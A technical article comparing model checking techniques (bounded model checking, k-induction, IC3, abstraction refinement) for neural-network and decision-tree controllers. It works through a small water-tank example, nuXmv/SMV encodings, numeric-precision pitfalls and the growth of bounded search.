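# Model checking learned controllers: bounded model checking, k-induction, IC3 and abstraction refinement compared

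## A learned controller as a system to be checked

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train rather than program by hand to choose a system's next action, such as how fast a computer sends data, which way a robot turns or whether a valve opens. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its choices through trial and reward, the function is usually called a policy, and the two terms are interchangeable here. There are normally far too many possible situations to test a policy in all of them, so it can pass every test and still end in a crash after some rare sequence of decisions.

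In model checking, the user writes a mathematical description of a system and a requirement, and a program called the model checker explores every behaviour that the description allows. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as either a confirmation that every behaviour meets the requirement or a trace of one that violates it. The paper distinguishes model checking from falsification, which only searches for violations. Falsification can find bugs quickly, but failing to find any does not show that none exist.

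Four model checking techniques are candidates for learned controllers. Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. k-induction tries to prove safety from short sequences of steps, IC3 builds a proof from many small conditions, and abstraction refinement merges similar states and splits them again where the merging was too coarse. Someone checking a trained controller needs to know which techniques can find faults, which can prove that there are none, and how large the controller and its environment can get before each technique stops producing results.

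### The policy and its environment

A policy maps what the controller observes to an action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement, in which the network outputs a probability for each action and the agent takes the most probable one. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. In the networks discussed here, that function is mostly the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so a network without memory always gives the same output for the same input. A model checker can therefore treat it as an ordinary mathematical function, though it may be a very large one.

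The policy's action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the policy's next input, so the two form a closed loop. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model this loop as a transition system ⟨S, I, T⟩. S is the set of states, and I is the set of states in which the system may start. T is the set of pairs (s, s′) such that the environment can move to s′ after the policy receives s and acts. A run is a sequence of states that begins in I and follows T at every step. A state is reachable if some run includes it.

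The network is deterministic, but its environment may not be, so a state can have many successors. For example, Aurora, one of the systems that Amir and colleagues examined, is a network that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Each state holds recent statistics on lost and delayed packets, and after each change of rate the rest of the internet may react in many ways.

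In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) split T into two conditions that must both hold. The first is a = f(s), meaning that the action a is the network's output for state s. The second is a relation between s, a and s′ that describes the environment. The split is convenient because the environment's condition is often a few lines long, while the network's can contain thousands of weights.

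### A tank with sixteen levels

A very small system is enough to show how the algorithms behave. A tank holds water at an integer level x between 0 and 15, and it starts at x = 5. The controller is a network with one neuron, which computes

y = max(0, x − 5).

If y is positive, the tank drains and the level drops to x − 1. Otherwise the tank fills and the level rises to x + 1. Level 9 is the bad state, the one that the system must never enter. In the notation above, S is {0, …, 15}, I is {5}, and T contains one successor for each level:

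| Level x | Output y | Action | Next level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | fill | 1 to 5 |
| 5 (start) | 0 | fill | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | drain | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 and 3 | drain | 6 and 7 |
| 9 (bad) | 4 | drain | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | drain | 9 |
| 11 to 15 | 6 to 10 | drain | 10 to 14 |

The level goes from 5 to 6, then back to 5, and so on forever. Only these two levels are reachable, so the system is safe.

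Levels 10 to 15 of the tank are unreachable, but water at any of them would drain one level at a time into level 9. An algorithm that works forwards from level 5 never reaches these levels, but one that considers arbitrary states must rule them out before it can conclude that the tank is safe.

A person can do all this by hand for sixteen states. But a system with ten such quantities instead of one has 16¹⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion, so listing them in a table like the one above is impractical.

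### Requirements, violations and invariants

The requirement on the tank is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* and noted that the two kinds need quite different proof techniques. Amir and colleagues give one of each for Aurora. Their safety property is that Aurora should not lower its sending rate when network conditions are excellent, and their liveness property is that it should eventually raise the rate if excellent conditions persist. For the tank, "the level returns to 5 again and again" is a liveness property, and it holds.

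Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference between safety and liveness precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so by some identifiable point, and no continuation can undo the violation. Any finite beginning of an execution can still be continued so that it satisfies a liveness property, because the good event could come later. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two kinds are enough to express any requirement on executions.

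When a requirement fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates the requirement. For a safety requirement, a finite run is enough. If the tank started at level 12, the run 12, 11, 10, 9 would be a counterexample, and an engineer could replay it step by step. For a liveness requirement, the counterexample must be an endless run in which the good event stops occurring. In a system with finitely many states, this is a path into a loop that contains no good state.

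The altered starting level also shows that safety is a property of the whole triple ⟨S, I, T⟩, not of the network alone. With the same neuron and weights, the system is safe if the tank starts at 5 and unsafe if it starts at 12.

Proving safety takes a different kind of object. Lamport's method for showing that a condition always holds has two parts: the condition is true at the start, and any step from a state where it is true leads to another state where it is true. A condition with both features is an inductive invariant. Zhou and Tripakis write the test for a candidate *Inv* as three implications:

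- *Init* ⟹ *Inv* (every initial state satisfies it);
- *Inv* ∧ *Next* ⟹ *Inv*′ (every step preserves it, where the prime marks the next state);
- *Inv* ⟹ *Safe* (it excludes the bad states).

The condition x ≤ 8 passes for the tank. The starting level, 5, satisfies it. Levels 0 to 5 fill to at most 6 and levels 6 to 8 drain to at most 7, so no step leads above 8. The condition also excludes 9. This is a complete proof for runs of any length, even though the tank never visits seven of the nine levels that x ≤ 8 admits, and it doesn't require computing the reachable states.

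The more obvious candidate, x ≠ 9, is true in every reachable state but not inductive, because level 10 satisfies it and the next level, 9, does not. Much of the work in the proof-producing algorithms goes into strengthening true requirements like this one until they are inductive.

### One decision or a whole run

Most tools for verifying neural networks check single decisions rather than runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods by the length of time they cover. Step-wise verification checks a single decision without considering the environment. The user gives a set X of inputs and a set Y of unacceptable outputs, and the tool either finds an input in X whose output lies in Y or establishes that there is none. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, X contains the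 sensor readings for that situation with a margin for noise, and the policy fails if any of those readings makes "forward" its preferred action. Multi-step verification checks the closed loop of policy and environment. It requires that, from every starting state in a given set, the state at every time t ≥ 0 is not unsafe.

Checking individual steps can miss an unsafe run or report a violation that no real run contains. The tank shows both errors. Suppose an engineer checks that the network drains whenever the level is above 5. The check passes because the network drains at all ten levels from 6 to 15, but a tank that started at 12 would still reach the bad state, level 9, after three steps. Suppose the engineer instead forbids draining at level 10, since that leads directly to the bad state. The check now fails, but the violation it reports can never occur in the real system, which starts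 at 5. Marzari and colleagues make the first point for policies in general: a policy that is robust at every individual step may still violate safety when small errors build up over a long run.

Marzari and colleagues call the step-wise tools the "most mature class" for reinforcement learning, and their table of methods supports this. Only three of its entries work over multiple steps, and only one of those, based on control theory, gives a formal guarantee rather than a probabilistic one. Mazouni and colleagues had already observed in 2023 that most work on network verification dealt with single calls, as in image classification, and ignored sequences of decisions.

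Part of the explanation is that runs are harder to check in principle than single evaluations. Deciding whether some permitted input to a ReLU network gives a specified output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains NP-complete with just one layer. An algorithm that always finishes does exist for single evaluations, but there may be none for the closed loop. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for ReLU controllers, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for all such systems, even when the environment is trivial, the weights are whole numbers and there is a single initial state. The result depends on an unlimited supply of states, so it does not apply to the tank or to any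 other model whose variables have fixed finite ranges. For those models a complete answer always exists, and the obstacle is the time and memory needed to get it.

Another, simpler reason is that reasoning about several consecutive calls of a network is much like reasoning about one considerably larger network, as Amir and colleagues point out. Checking twenty decisions by a policy with 300 neurons involves 6,000 neurons, plus a copy of the environment for each decision.

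Marzari and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem, and their own speed comparison covers only single decisions under sensor noise. The complaint seems fair for policies learned by reinforcement learning, but it is too strong for feedback controllers more broadly, since there are two separate competitions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names VNN-COMP for networks on their own (open-loop) and ARCH-COMP, whose reports cover networks that steer a physical system (closed-loop). A few tools do both, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, as one of them.

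*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports tests on the nine ARCH-COMP problems of 2025, which are closed-loop benchmarks with small controllers. One controller has two hidden layers of 25 ReLU units, another has five layers of 20, and another has three layers of 100. The task for the last is to show that four quantities stay between −2 and 2 for 20 time steps. Such a proof covers a short run rather than a single decision, but it does not show that the bounds hold after step 20.

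### Formulas and diagrams

A model checker generally represents sets of states instead of storing each state individually. It usually writes these sets as logical formulas and passes the formulas to a solver.

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. "a and not b" has a solution; "a and not a" has none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that may also contain numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe how model checkers use one: a formula I(x) that exactly the initial states satisfy, and a formula T(x, x′) that holds when x′ can follow x. For the tank, I is x = 5 and T is

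y = max(0, x − 5) ∧ ((y > 0 ∧ x′ = x − 1) ∨ (y = 0 ∧ x′ = x + 1)),

with both levels between 0 and 15. Add x′ = 9 to T, and the solver returns the only solution, x = 10. Add x ≤ 8 and x′ > 8 instead, and the formula has no solution, which is the middle condition of the invariant proof above. When a formula describes a whole run from an initial state to a bad one, its solution spells out the counterexample state by state. Keeping numbers as numbers can also make the formulas far shorter than their true/false equivalents, exponentially so in some cases according to Barrett and Tinelli.

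The older alternative is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit after another and ends in "true" or "false". It can represent a set of states by returning "true" for exactly the members. The tank's level takes four bits, and its two reachable levels are 0101 and 0110 in binary. A BDD can recognise them with five tests, which check that the first bit is 0, the second is 1, and the last two differ. Bryant's 1986 paper *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* showed that if every path tests the bits in the same order and the graph contains no redundant parts, each set has exactly one diagram. A model checker can therefore compare two graphs to find out whether their sets are equal, and so whether another step has added any new states.

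The weakness of BDDs is that, for some functions, their size grows exponentially with the number of bits. Bryant proved that integer multiplication is one of these functions, whatever the order of the tests. His proof does not settle whether the BDDs for a trained network must also be this large, because the network's weights are fixed and only one factor in each product varies. But BDDs are less suited to arithmetic than to some other functions, and a neural network is mostly arithmetic.

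Zhou and Tripakis used a solver to check that a step preserves a candidate invariant, with the network and environment encoded in one formula. In their experiments, every such check on a network larger than 2 × 56 neurons exceeded the one-hour limit. General SMT solvers struggled with the size of the network, and specialised network verifiers could not handle the environment, so Zhou and Tripakis divided the check between the two. A network verifier bounds the controller's outputs on one region of the invariant at a time, and an SMT solver checks that the environment, given those outputs, stays inside the invariant. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the region into smaller ones. This method completed the check in seconds for networks of up to 2 × 1024 neurons, but the user still has to supply the candidate invariant.

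## Writing a neural network into a model checker

Several studies of learned controllers use NuSMV or its successor nuXmv, model checkers that read a small language called SMV. An SMV model lists a system's variables, their starting values and a rule for the next value of each. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), an Italian research institute, maintains both programs. NuSMV is open source and still receives fixes, most recently in *Version 2.7.1* (2025). However, in the notes to *Version 2.7.0* (2024), FBK asked users to consider switching to nuXmv. nuXmv is available only as a binary for academic or non-commercial use, according to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*.

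### What the two programs accept

NuSMV requires every variable to have finitely many values. A variable can be true or false, one of a list of names, an integer in a fixed range such as 0..15, or a word with a fixed number of bits. NuSMV explores models with BDDs or passes them to a SAT solver for bounded model checking and induction.

In *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker*, Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues describe the newer algorithms that nuXmv adds for finite models, including IC3. nuXmv also adds unbounded integers and reals, and it checks models that use them with an SMT solver instead of a SAT solver.

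| Technique | NuSMV | nuXmv, finite models | nuXmv, unbounded integers or reals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search with BDDs | yes | yes | no |
| Bounded model checking | SAT | SAT | SMT |
| k-induction | SAT | SAT | SMT |
| IC3 | no | SAT | SMT |
| Abstraction refinement | no | combined with IC3 | predicate abstraction, alone or combined with k-induction or IC3 |

A model checker's settings matter as well as the techniques it offers. Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues (2019) explain in *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* that the induction command inherited from NuSMV uses single steps (k = 1) unless the user selects a stronger algorithm. They also warn that a command may run forever or return "unknown" when the model uses unbounded types.

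Neither program has a construct for neural networks. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann point this out for nuXmv in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, and FBK lists no such feature. Users therefore have to write the policy in ordinary SMV expressions, by hand or with a translation program. There are four main ways to do this, and the choice determines which techniques can run, how large the model becomes and whether a proof applies to the deployed network.

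### A table of every input

The simplest method is to run the network on every possible input and list the results. For the tank, the whole model is short:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  x : 0..15;
DEFINE
  drain := case
    x = 0  : FALSE;  x = 1  : FALSE;  x = 2  : FALSE;  x = 3  : FALSE;
    x = 4  : FALSE;  x = 5  : FALSE;  x = 6  : TRUE;   x = 7  : TRUE;
    x = 8  : TRUE;   x = 9  : TRUE;   x = 10 : TRUE;   x = 11 : TRUE;
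    x = 12 : TRUE;   x = 13 : TRUE;   x = 14 : TRUE;   x = 15 : TRUE;
  esac;
ASSIGN
  init(x) := 5;
  next(x) := case
    drain : x - 1;
    TRUE  : x + 1;
  esac;
INVARSPEC x != 9;
```

The `VAR` line gives the set of states S, `init` gives the starting states I, and `next` gives the transitions T. `INVARSPEC` states a condition that must hold in every reachable state. A `case` expression returns the value paired with the first true condition, so the final `TRUE` means "otherwise". `DEFINE` introduces an abbreviation, which the program replaces with its full expression. The policy therefore adds no variables, and the model still has sixteen states.

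BehaVerify, a tool for checking robot controllers, builds such tables automatically. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose network receives four integers, the coordinates of the drone and of its goal on a 10 × 10 grid. The tool runs the network on all 10⁴ combinations and writes a `case` expression with 10,000 rows. None of the network's 1,000 hidden neurons appear in the SMV model, so a network with a million neurons would produce a table of the same length.

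The number of rows in the table is the product of the number of values each input can take. Four inputs with 100 values each need 100 million rows, and a fifth such input raises that to 10 billion. Even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, so a table is infeasible for a controller that works from a camera. Some tables have a much shorter equivalent (the tank's sixteen rows amount to "drain if x > 5"), but the translator still has to evaluate the network on every input to discover this.

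A table built by running the deployed network matches it exactly, including its rounding errors, if two conditions hold. First, the deployed controller must receive only the whole-number inputs listed in the table. If the tank's real sensor can report 5.5, no row covers that case. Second, the deployed software must compute the same results as the software that filled in the table. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding could change which of two almost equal actions the network chooses.

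### The network as symbolic constraints

The alternative is to write down the network's arithmetic and leave the evaluation to the solver. The model must then also contain the final choice of the action with the largest output, an operation called argmax. The tank's network has only one neuron, but two outputs added to it, 1 − y for filling and y for draining, give the same decisions at all sixteen levels. Only the DEFINE part of the model changes:

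```
DEFINE
  z       := x - 5;
  y       := case z > 0 : z; TRUE : 0; esac;
  q_fill  := 1 - y;
  q_drain := y;
  drain   := q_drain > q_fill;
```

The second line is the ReLU. As a logical formula it reads

(z > 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0),

which is a choice between two cases, each of them linear. Vinzent and colleagues identify this as the main new difficulty that a neural policy brings: the formula contains one such disjunction for every ReLU neuron. With more than two actions, argmax becomes a longer set of comparisons, in which an action wins if its output is at least as large as every other. The model must also break ties in the same way as the deployed code.

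For a policy with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and five actions, the formula has 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 5 = 4,672 products of a weight and a value, and 128 case splits. These numbers stay the same whether each input has ten values or a million, so the formula stays compact even when a table would be too long to store. But the 128 splits allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of active and inactive neurons, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

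Most of those patterns never occur. If each of the four inputs has ten values, there are at most 10,000 patterns, because each combination of values produces exactly one. The solver must determine from the weights which patterns are possible, and in the worst case it has to try a great many. It can skip a split when the inputs being considered determine the sign of z. For example, for the tank at levels 6 to 15, z is always positive and the ReLU reduces to y = z. Queries about a small region of states therefore tend to be faster than queries about all states at once. For the example policy, each further decision in a query adds 128 splits.

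The engines in nuXmv were built for other kinds of system. Cavada and colleagues report that it placed among the first four in the 2013 hardware model checking competition and solved more integer-arithmetic problems than the rival tools they tested. If nuXmv struggles with a policy, poor implementation is therefore an unlikely explanation. Vinzent and colleagues blame the form of the problem, because standard tools were not designed for transition conditions that contain a disjunction for each neuron.

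In *FANNet*, an early example of symbolic translation, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) translated a network with 6 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 2 outputs into SMV. The network classified leukaemia samples, so there was no environment or sequence of decisions. They let nuXmv choose a whole-number percentage of noise for each input, and narrowed the permitted range until nuXmv found no misclassification, at ±11%. Before adding noise, they compared the SMV model's outputs with the known labels of the test samples. This is a sensible precaution for controllers too, though comparing the model with the trained network would be a stricter test of the translation.

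### Exact fractions and rounded numbers

nuXmv's "real" type contains the rational numbers, and its arithmetic is exact. Computers normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The weights can be entered without error, since every floating-point weight is a fraction and nuXmv accepts fractions as constants, but the sums can differ. In 32-bit floating point, which has about seven significant digits, adding 1, then 10⁸, then −10⁸ gives 0, while the exact answer is 1.

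Trained weights are rarely that extreme, but the outputs for two actions can be so close that a tiny rounding error changes the action. A symbolic model over the rationals is therefore exact only for an idealised network. This is a minor problem for counterexamples, because an engineer can run the deployed network along the reported path and see whether it makes the same choices, but there is no such simple test for a proof of safety. Software verifiers that work on program code can model the rounding directly, though this takes more computation.

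NuSMV has no fractions at all, and in nuXmv a policy with integer states and fractional weights mixes two number types. Bozzano and colleagues mention such mixtures as one reason why the IC3 command for temporal properties may end with "unknown". Rescaling avoids the problem. For any positive c,

max(0, c·z) = c · max(0, z),

so multiplying a neuron's weights and constant by c multiplies its output by c and changes nothing else. The neuron max(0, 0.5x − 2.25), for example, becomes max(0, 2x − 9) with c = 4. If the later layers take the factor into account and all final outputs end up on the same scale, argmax picks the same action as before. The integers can become very large after a few layers, though.

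### Fixed-width bit vectors

A third encoding stores each number as a fixed-width bit vector. The model is then finite however the network is built, so the SAT-based algorithms apply and BDDs are at least possible. *BehaVerify* includes symbolic modes over both reals and bit vectors, but its published experiments use only tables and don't show how well the other modes scale. The version of IC3 in *Infinite-state Invariant Checking with IC3 and Predicate Abstraction* handles bit vectors as well as linear arithmetic over integers and rationals.

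nuXmv computes every sum and product of N-bit words modulo 2ᴺ, and a careless choice of N changes the policy. Suppose an engineer stores the tank's level as an unsigned four-bit word, which holds values from 0 to 15, and keeps the original rule of draining whenever y is positive. At level 4, x − 5 is 15 instead of −1. The ReLU has no effect because unsigned numbers are never negative, and the tank drains when it should fill. The level falls from 4 to 0, wraps around to 15 and reaches 9 after eleven steps. In the real system, a tank that starts at 4 fills to 5 and stays safe. Signed five-bit words, which run from −16 to 15, remove the error.

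Larger networks need much wider words. The product of two signed eight-bit numbers takes 16 bits, and a sum of 64 such products takes 22. If the model keeps all of these bits, the formula grows with the word width as well as the number of weights, because each addition and multiplication is encoded as a small circuit for the SAT solver. If the model drops some bits, it has to round, and the result depends on the rounding method. Integer division in nuXmv rounds towards zero, so −3/2 is −1, but shifting the signed word for −3 one place to the right gives −2.

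A bit-vector model is exact if the deployed network is quantised (it computes with integers of limited width) and the model copies the network's integer widths, rounding and overflow. For a floating-point network, it is another approximation.

### Decision trees

Some learned policies are not neural networks. A decision tree asks a series of questions of the form "is v < α?", where v is one input and α is a constant, and ends at a leaf that contains a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from several trees. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, study policies with one ensemble per action, which choose the action with the highest total. In SMV each tree is a nested `case` expression. The tank needs a single question:

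```
DEFINE
  drain := case x < 6 : FALSE; TRUE : TRUE; esac;
```

A tree with eight leaves has seven splits, so 50 such trees have 350. There are 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, ways to pick one leaf from each tree, so the worst case looks no better than for a neural network. But the conditions are much simpler. Each involves one variable and one constant, while a neuron's condition involves every value in the layer before it. Tests on the same variable also constrain each other, since x < 6 must be true if x < 3 is. Jain and colleagues found their tree policies typically much faster to verify than neural ones.

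The tree model represents a deployed tree policy exactly, apart from possible rounding when the leaf values are added. However, Jain and colleagues trained their trees to imitate neural policies, and a proof about such a tree does not apply to the original network, so an engineer who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the tree.

### The environment in the model

The other half of the model is the environment, and here no translation program can guarantee accuracy. SMV lets the user leave a choice open by writing a set of values. If the tank's pump is unreliable and may add between one and four units, the last line of `next(x)` becomes

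```
TRUE : {x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, x + 4};
```

and the model checker explores all four possibilities. The tank can now go from level 5 to level 9 in one step, although the network has not changed.

Open choices have no probabilities. Vinzent and colleagues trained policies in settings where moving a block could fail with some probability, and for verification they replaced this probability with an open choice between success and failure. The resulting worst-case analysis suits safety properties when any possible violation is unacceptable, but it can be too pessimistic for liveness. Suppose the tank's drain valve sometimes sticks, so that draining leads to either x − 1 or x. The model then includes a run in which the valve sticks forever at level 6, and the property "the level returns to 5 again and again" fails, even if the probability of that run is zero. The user can exclude the run with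 a fairness constraint requiring the valve to work infinitely often.

Writing a controller in nuXmv also involves an assumption about timing, because all variables in a nuXmv model change together, one step at a time. Serbinowska and colleagues likewise assume that the environment changes only between the controller's decisions. This is reasonable for a slow tank, but less so for a drone near a moving obstacle. Any delay that matters has to be modelled with extra variables.

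An error in the transitions can also hide violations. Under the definition Vinzent and colleagues use, the run stops if the policy selects an impossible action, because there is no next state. A policy that gets stuck at once would therefore count as safe. One remedy, which Jain and colleagues call applicability filtering, restricts argmax to the actions possible in the current state. This makes the formula larger, because it must include the conditions under which each action is possible, but the policy can no longer pass the check by getting stuck, as long as every state allows some action.

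## Bounded model checking: searching for a violation within k steps

Bounded model checking (BMC) combines several steps of a system into one formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for a run that reaches a bad state. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced the method for hardware circuits as an alternative to binary decision diagrams. BMC needs no change for a learned controller, because the network is part of each step.

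### The formula and the loop

Let I and T be the formulas for the initial states and the steps, as before, and let B(s) hold for the bad states. For a safety property, the formula at depth k is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

The first part forces s₀ to sₖ to form a run, and the bracket at the end requires at least one of these states to be bad. Each T includes the network, so the formula contains k copies of the network. The copies share their weights, but each has its own variables for the neuron values. If the requirement concerns the action (such as "never lower the sending rate when conditions are excellent"), the formula needs one more copy to compute the action chosen in sₖ.

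The algorithm is a loop:

1. Set k to 0.
2. Give the solver the formula for depth k.
3. If the formula is satisfiable, stop. The solution lists the states s₀ to sₖ, and they are a counterexample.
4. If it is unsatisfiable, no run reaches a bad state within k steps. Add 1 to k and return to step 2.

In practice the loop often ends in a third way, when the solver runs out of time or memory. The user then knows only that the system is safe up to the last depth the solver finished. This guarantee is still stronger than what testing offers, because it covers every initial state and every reaction of the environment. But if a robot's controller makes ten decisions a second, a search to depth 20 covers only two seconds of operation.

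Raising k by one each time makes the first counterexample a shortest one, which is easier to understand. Skipping depths can also miss violations, because the formula for depth 20 has a solution only if the run can continue for 20 steps. Biere and colleagues assume that every state has a successor, so runs can always continue. In a model where a crash ends the run, a user who begins at depth 20 would miss a crash at step 3.

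### The tank with two different networks

The tank's network computes y = max(0, x − 5), and the level alternates between 5 and 6. At depth 0 the formula requires x₀ to be both 5 and 9, which is impossible. The level is 6 at depth 1, 5 again at depth 2, and so on, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" at every depth. None of these results rules out a violation one step later, so the search runs forever without proving that the tank is safe. Checking the invariant x ≤ 8 over a single step does prove it.

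Now suppose training had produced a bias of −8 instead of −5. The neuron computes y = max(0, x − 8), so the tank keeps filling up to and including level 8.

| Depth k | Copies of the network | Run | Solver's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | unsatisfiable |
| 1 | 1 | 5, 6 | unsatisfiable |
| 2 | 2 | 5, 6, 7 | unsatisfiable |
| 3 | 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | unsatisfiable |
| 4 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | satisfiable |

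The formula at depth 4 consists of these conditions, the second and third of them repeated for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3:

- x₀ = 5
- yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − 8)
- (yᵢ > 0 ∧ xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − 1) ∨ (yᵢ = 0 ∧ xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + 1)
- x₀ = 9 ∨ x₁ = 9 ∨ x₂ = 9 ∨ x₃ = 9 ∨ x₄ = 9

Its only solution sets every yᵢ to 0 and the levels to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Up to depth 3, the solver gives the same answers for this network as for the safe one.

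The environment can be less predictable than this. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a tool that reads such queries from short scripts and passes them to existing network verifiers. In one example script, the state consists of two numbers between −1 and 1. After a positive action, each number may rise by up to 0.5; otherwise, each may fall by up to 0.5. The policy's output must stay at −2 or above for k decisions. Each state has infinitely many successors, but the script describes them with only a pair of inequalities per step, and the solver chooses the values. With such a loose description, however, a counterexample may depend on a change that would never happen in the real environment.

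### Endless runs

A liveness property fails only on an infinite run, which a formula with k steps cannot list in full. Biere and colleagues solved this by looking for a run that loops. They added the condition that the system can step from sₖ back to an earlier state or to sₖ itself, and that the resulting infinite run violates the property. Every possible returning step starts from sₖ, so one more copy of the network is enough to encode them all.

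With the bias of −8, the tank also violates "the level returns to 5 again and again". The run 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 can step back from 9 to 8, and the loop between 8 and 9 does not contain 5. The solver finds this violation at depth 4 as well. If the states are real-valued, however, a run may never return to exactly the same state, so the search can miss a violation at every depth.

For the simplest liveness properties, which require something good to happen at least once, an "unsatisfiable" answer can be a proof. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives a formula describing a run of k steps that starts in an initial state and never includes the good event. Suppose the tank with the original network starts at level 12 and must eventually reach level 6. It drains one level per step and reaches 6 after six steps. No six-step run avoids level 6, so the formula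 is unsatisfiable at depth 6 and the property holds, whatever happens afterwards. This argument again assumes that runs cannot stop early.

### When a bounded search becomes a proof

If a search for safety violations goes deep enough and finds none, it proves that none exist. The survey by Biere and colleagues calls a sufficient depth the completeness threshold. For a safety property, this is the smallest number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached. Longer runs only revisit states that the search has already covered.

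The threshold for the original tank is 1, since one step from level 5 reaches level 6 and no other level is reachable. A user who knew this could stop after depth 1 and declare the tank safe. With the bias of −8, levels 5 to 9 are reachable and the threshold is 4. The environment and the starting level are the same in both systems, so the threshold depends on the trained weights. An engineer who retrains the network has to work it out again.

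The threshold is hard to compute, because confirming that i steps are enough means showing that for every run of i + 1 steps there exists a run of at most i steps with the same final state. Combining "for every" with "there exists" makes this considerably harder than a SAT problem. The survey therefore suggests using the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which a SAT solver can find. A shortest route never visits a state twice, so this length is at least as large as the true threshold. The solver looks for a run of i steps from an initial state in which all i + 1 states differ. If there is none, every reachable state can be reached within i − 1 steps. For the original tank, no such run exists at i = 2, because the third level would have to be 5 again. One step is therefore enough, and the "unsatisfiable" answer at depth 1 completes the proof.

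The substitute works well for some systems. In one of the 1999 experiments, on a circuit that rotates the contents of a row of registers, it equaled the number of registers. But it can be far too large. If any of sixteen states can follow any other, a single step reaches them all, while a run without repetition can last 15 steps. A system described by four variables with ten values each could have such a run of 9,999 steps, and for a policy with 128 ReLUs the formula would then contain almost 1.3 million neurons. An environment that can react in many ways makes long runs more likely, because it gives the system more ways to avoid repeating a state. With real-valued states there may be no limit. For example, a controller that halves the distance to its target at every step never repeats a state.

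A search to depth 20 is complete, however, if a task always ends after 20 decisions. Amir and colleagues point out that real systems often run for much longer, or indefinitely. Their model of the internet controller Aurora is another special case because they let it start in any state. No step can then reach a new state, so the threshold for a safety property is zero, and a query with a single copy of the network is enough to prove or refute it. This doesn't help with liveness properties, which concern whole runs.

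### What each further step costs

The formula grows in proportion to k. Biere and colleagues gave a translation for general temporal properties whose size grew with the square of k, but the 2003 survey has one that is linear. Consider again the policy with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and five actions:

| Steps | Products of a weight and a value | Case splits (ReLUs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
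| 1 | 4,672 | 128 |
| 5 | 23,360 | 640 |
| 20 | 93,440 | 2,560 |

If the four inputs have ten values each, a table is an alternative. Twenty copies of it have 200,000 rows and no ReLUs.

A formula of this size is easy to store, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. As with a single decision, most of the 2²⁵⁶⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons cannot occur, and the number that can occur depends largely on the environment. With one initial state and a fully predictable environment, there is one run, and the solver can calculate it by substitution, as it does for the tank. With 10,000 initial states and a predictable environment, there are at most 10,000 runs. But if the environment can react in two ways at each step, each initial state has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) runs of 20 steps, for a total of up to about ten billion. Trying them one by one would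 be too slow, so the solver has to find reasons that exclude large groups of runs at once.

Finding such reasons becomes harder at later steps, because each decision affects the inputs to the next. Suppose the tank with the original network may start at any level from 0 to 4. In the first copy of the network, x − 5 is always negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. The levels then rise to between 1 and 5, and the second copy also outputs 0. At the third copy the level is between 2 and 6, so the neuron may be active or inactive, and the solver has to consider both cases. In a larger policy, this can happen to many neurons at once as the range of possible states widens from step to step. The solver can reuse earlier work, though, because the formula for depth k + 1 repeats the steps of the formula for depth k and adds one. Anything the solver has deduced about the repeated steps remains true.

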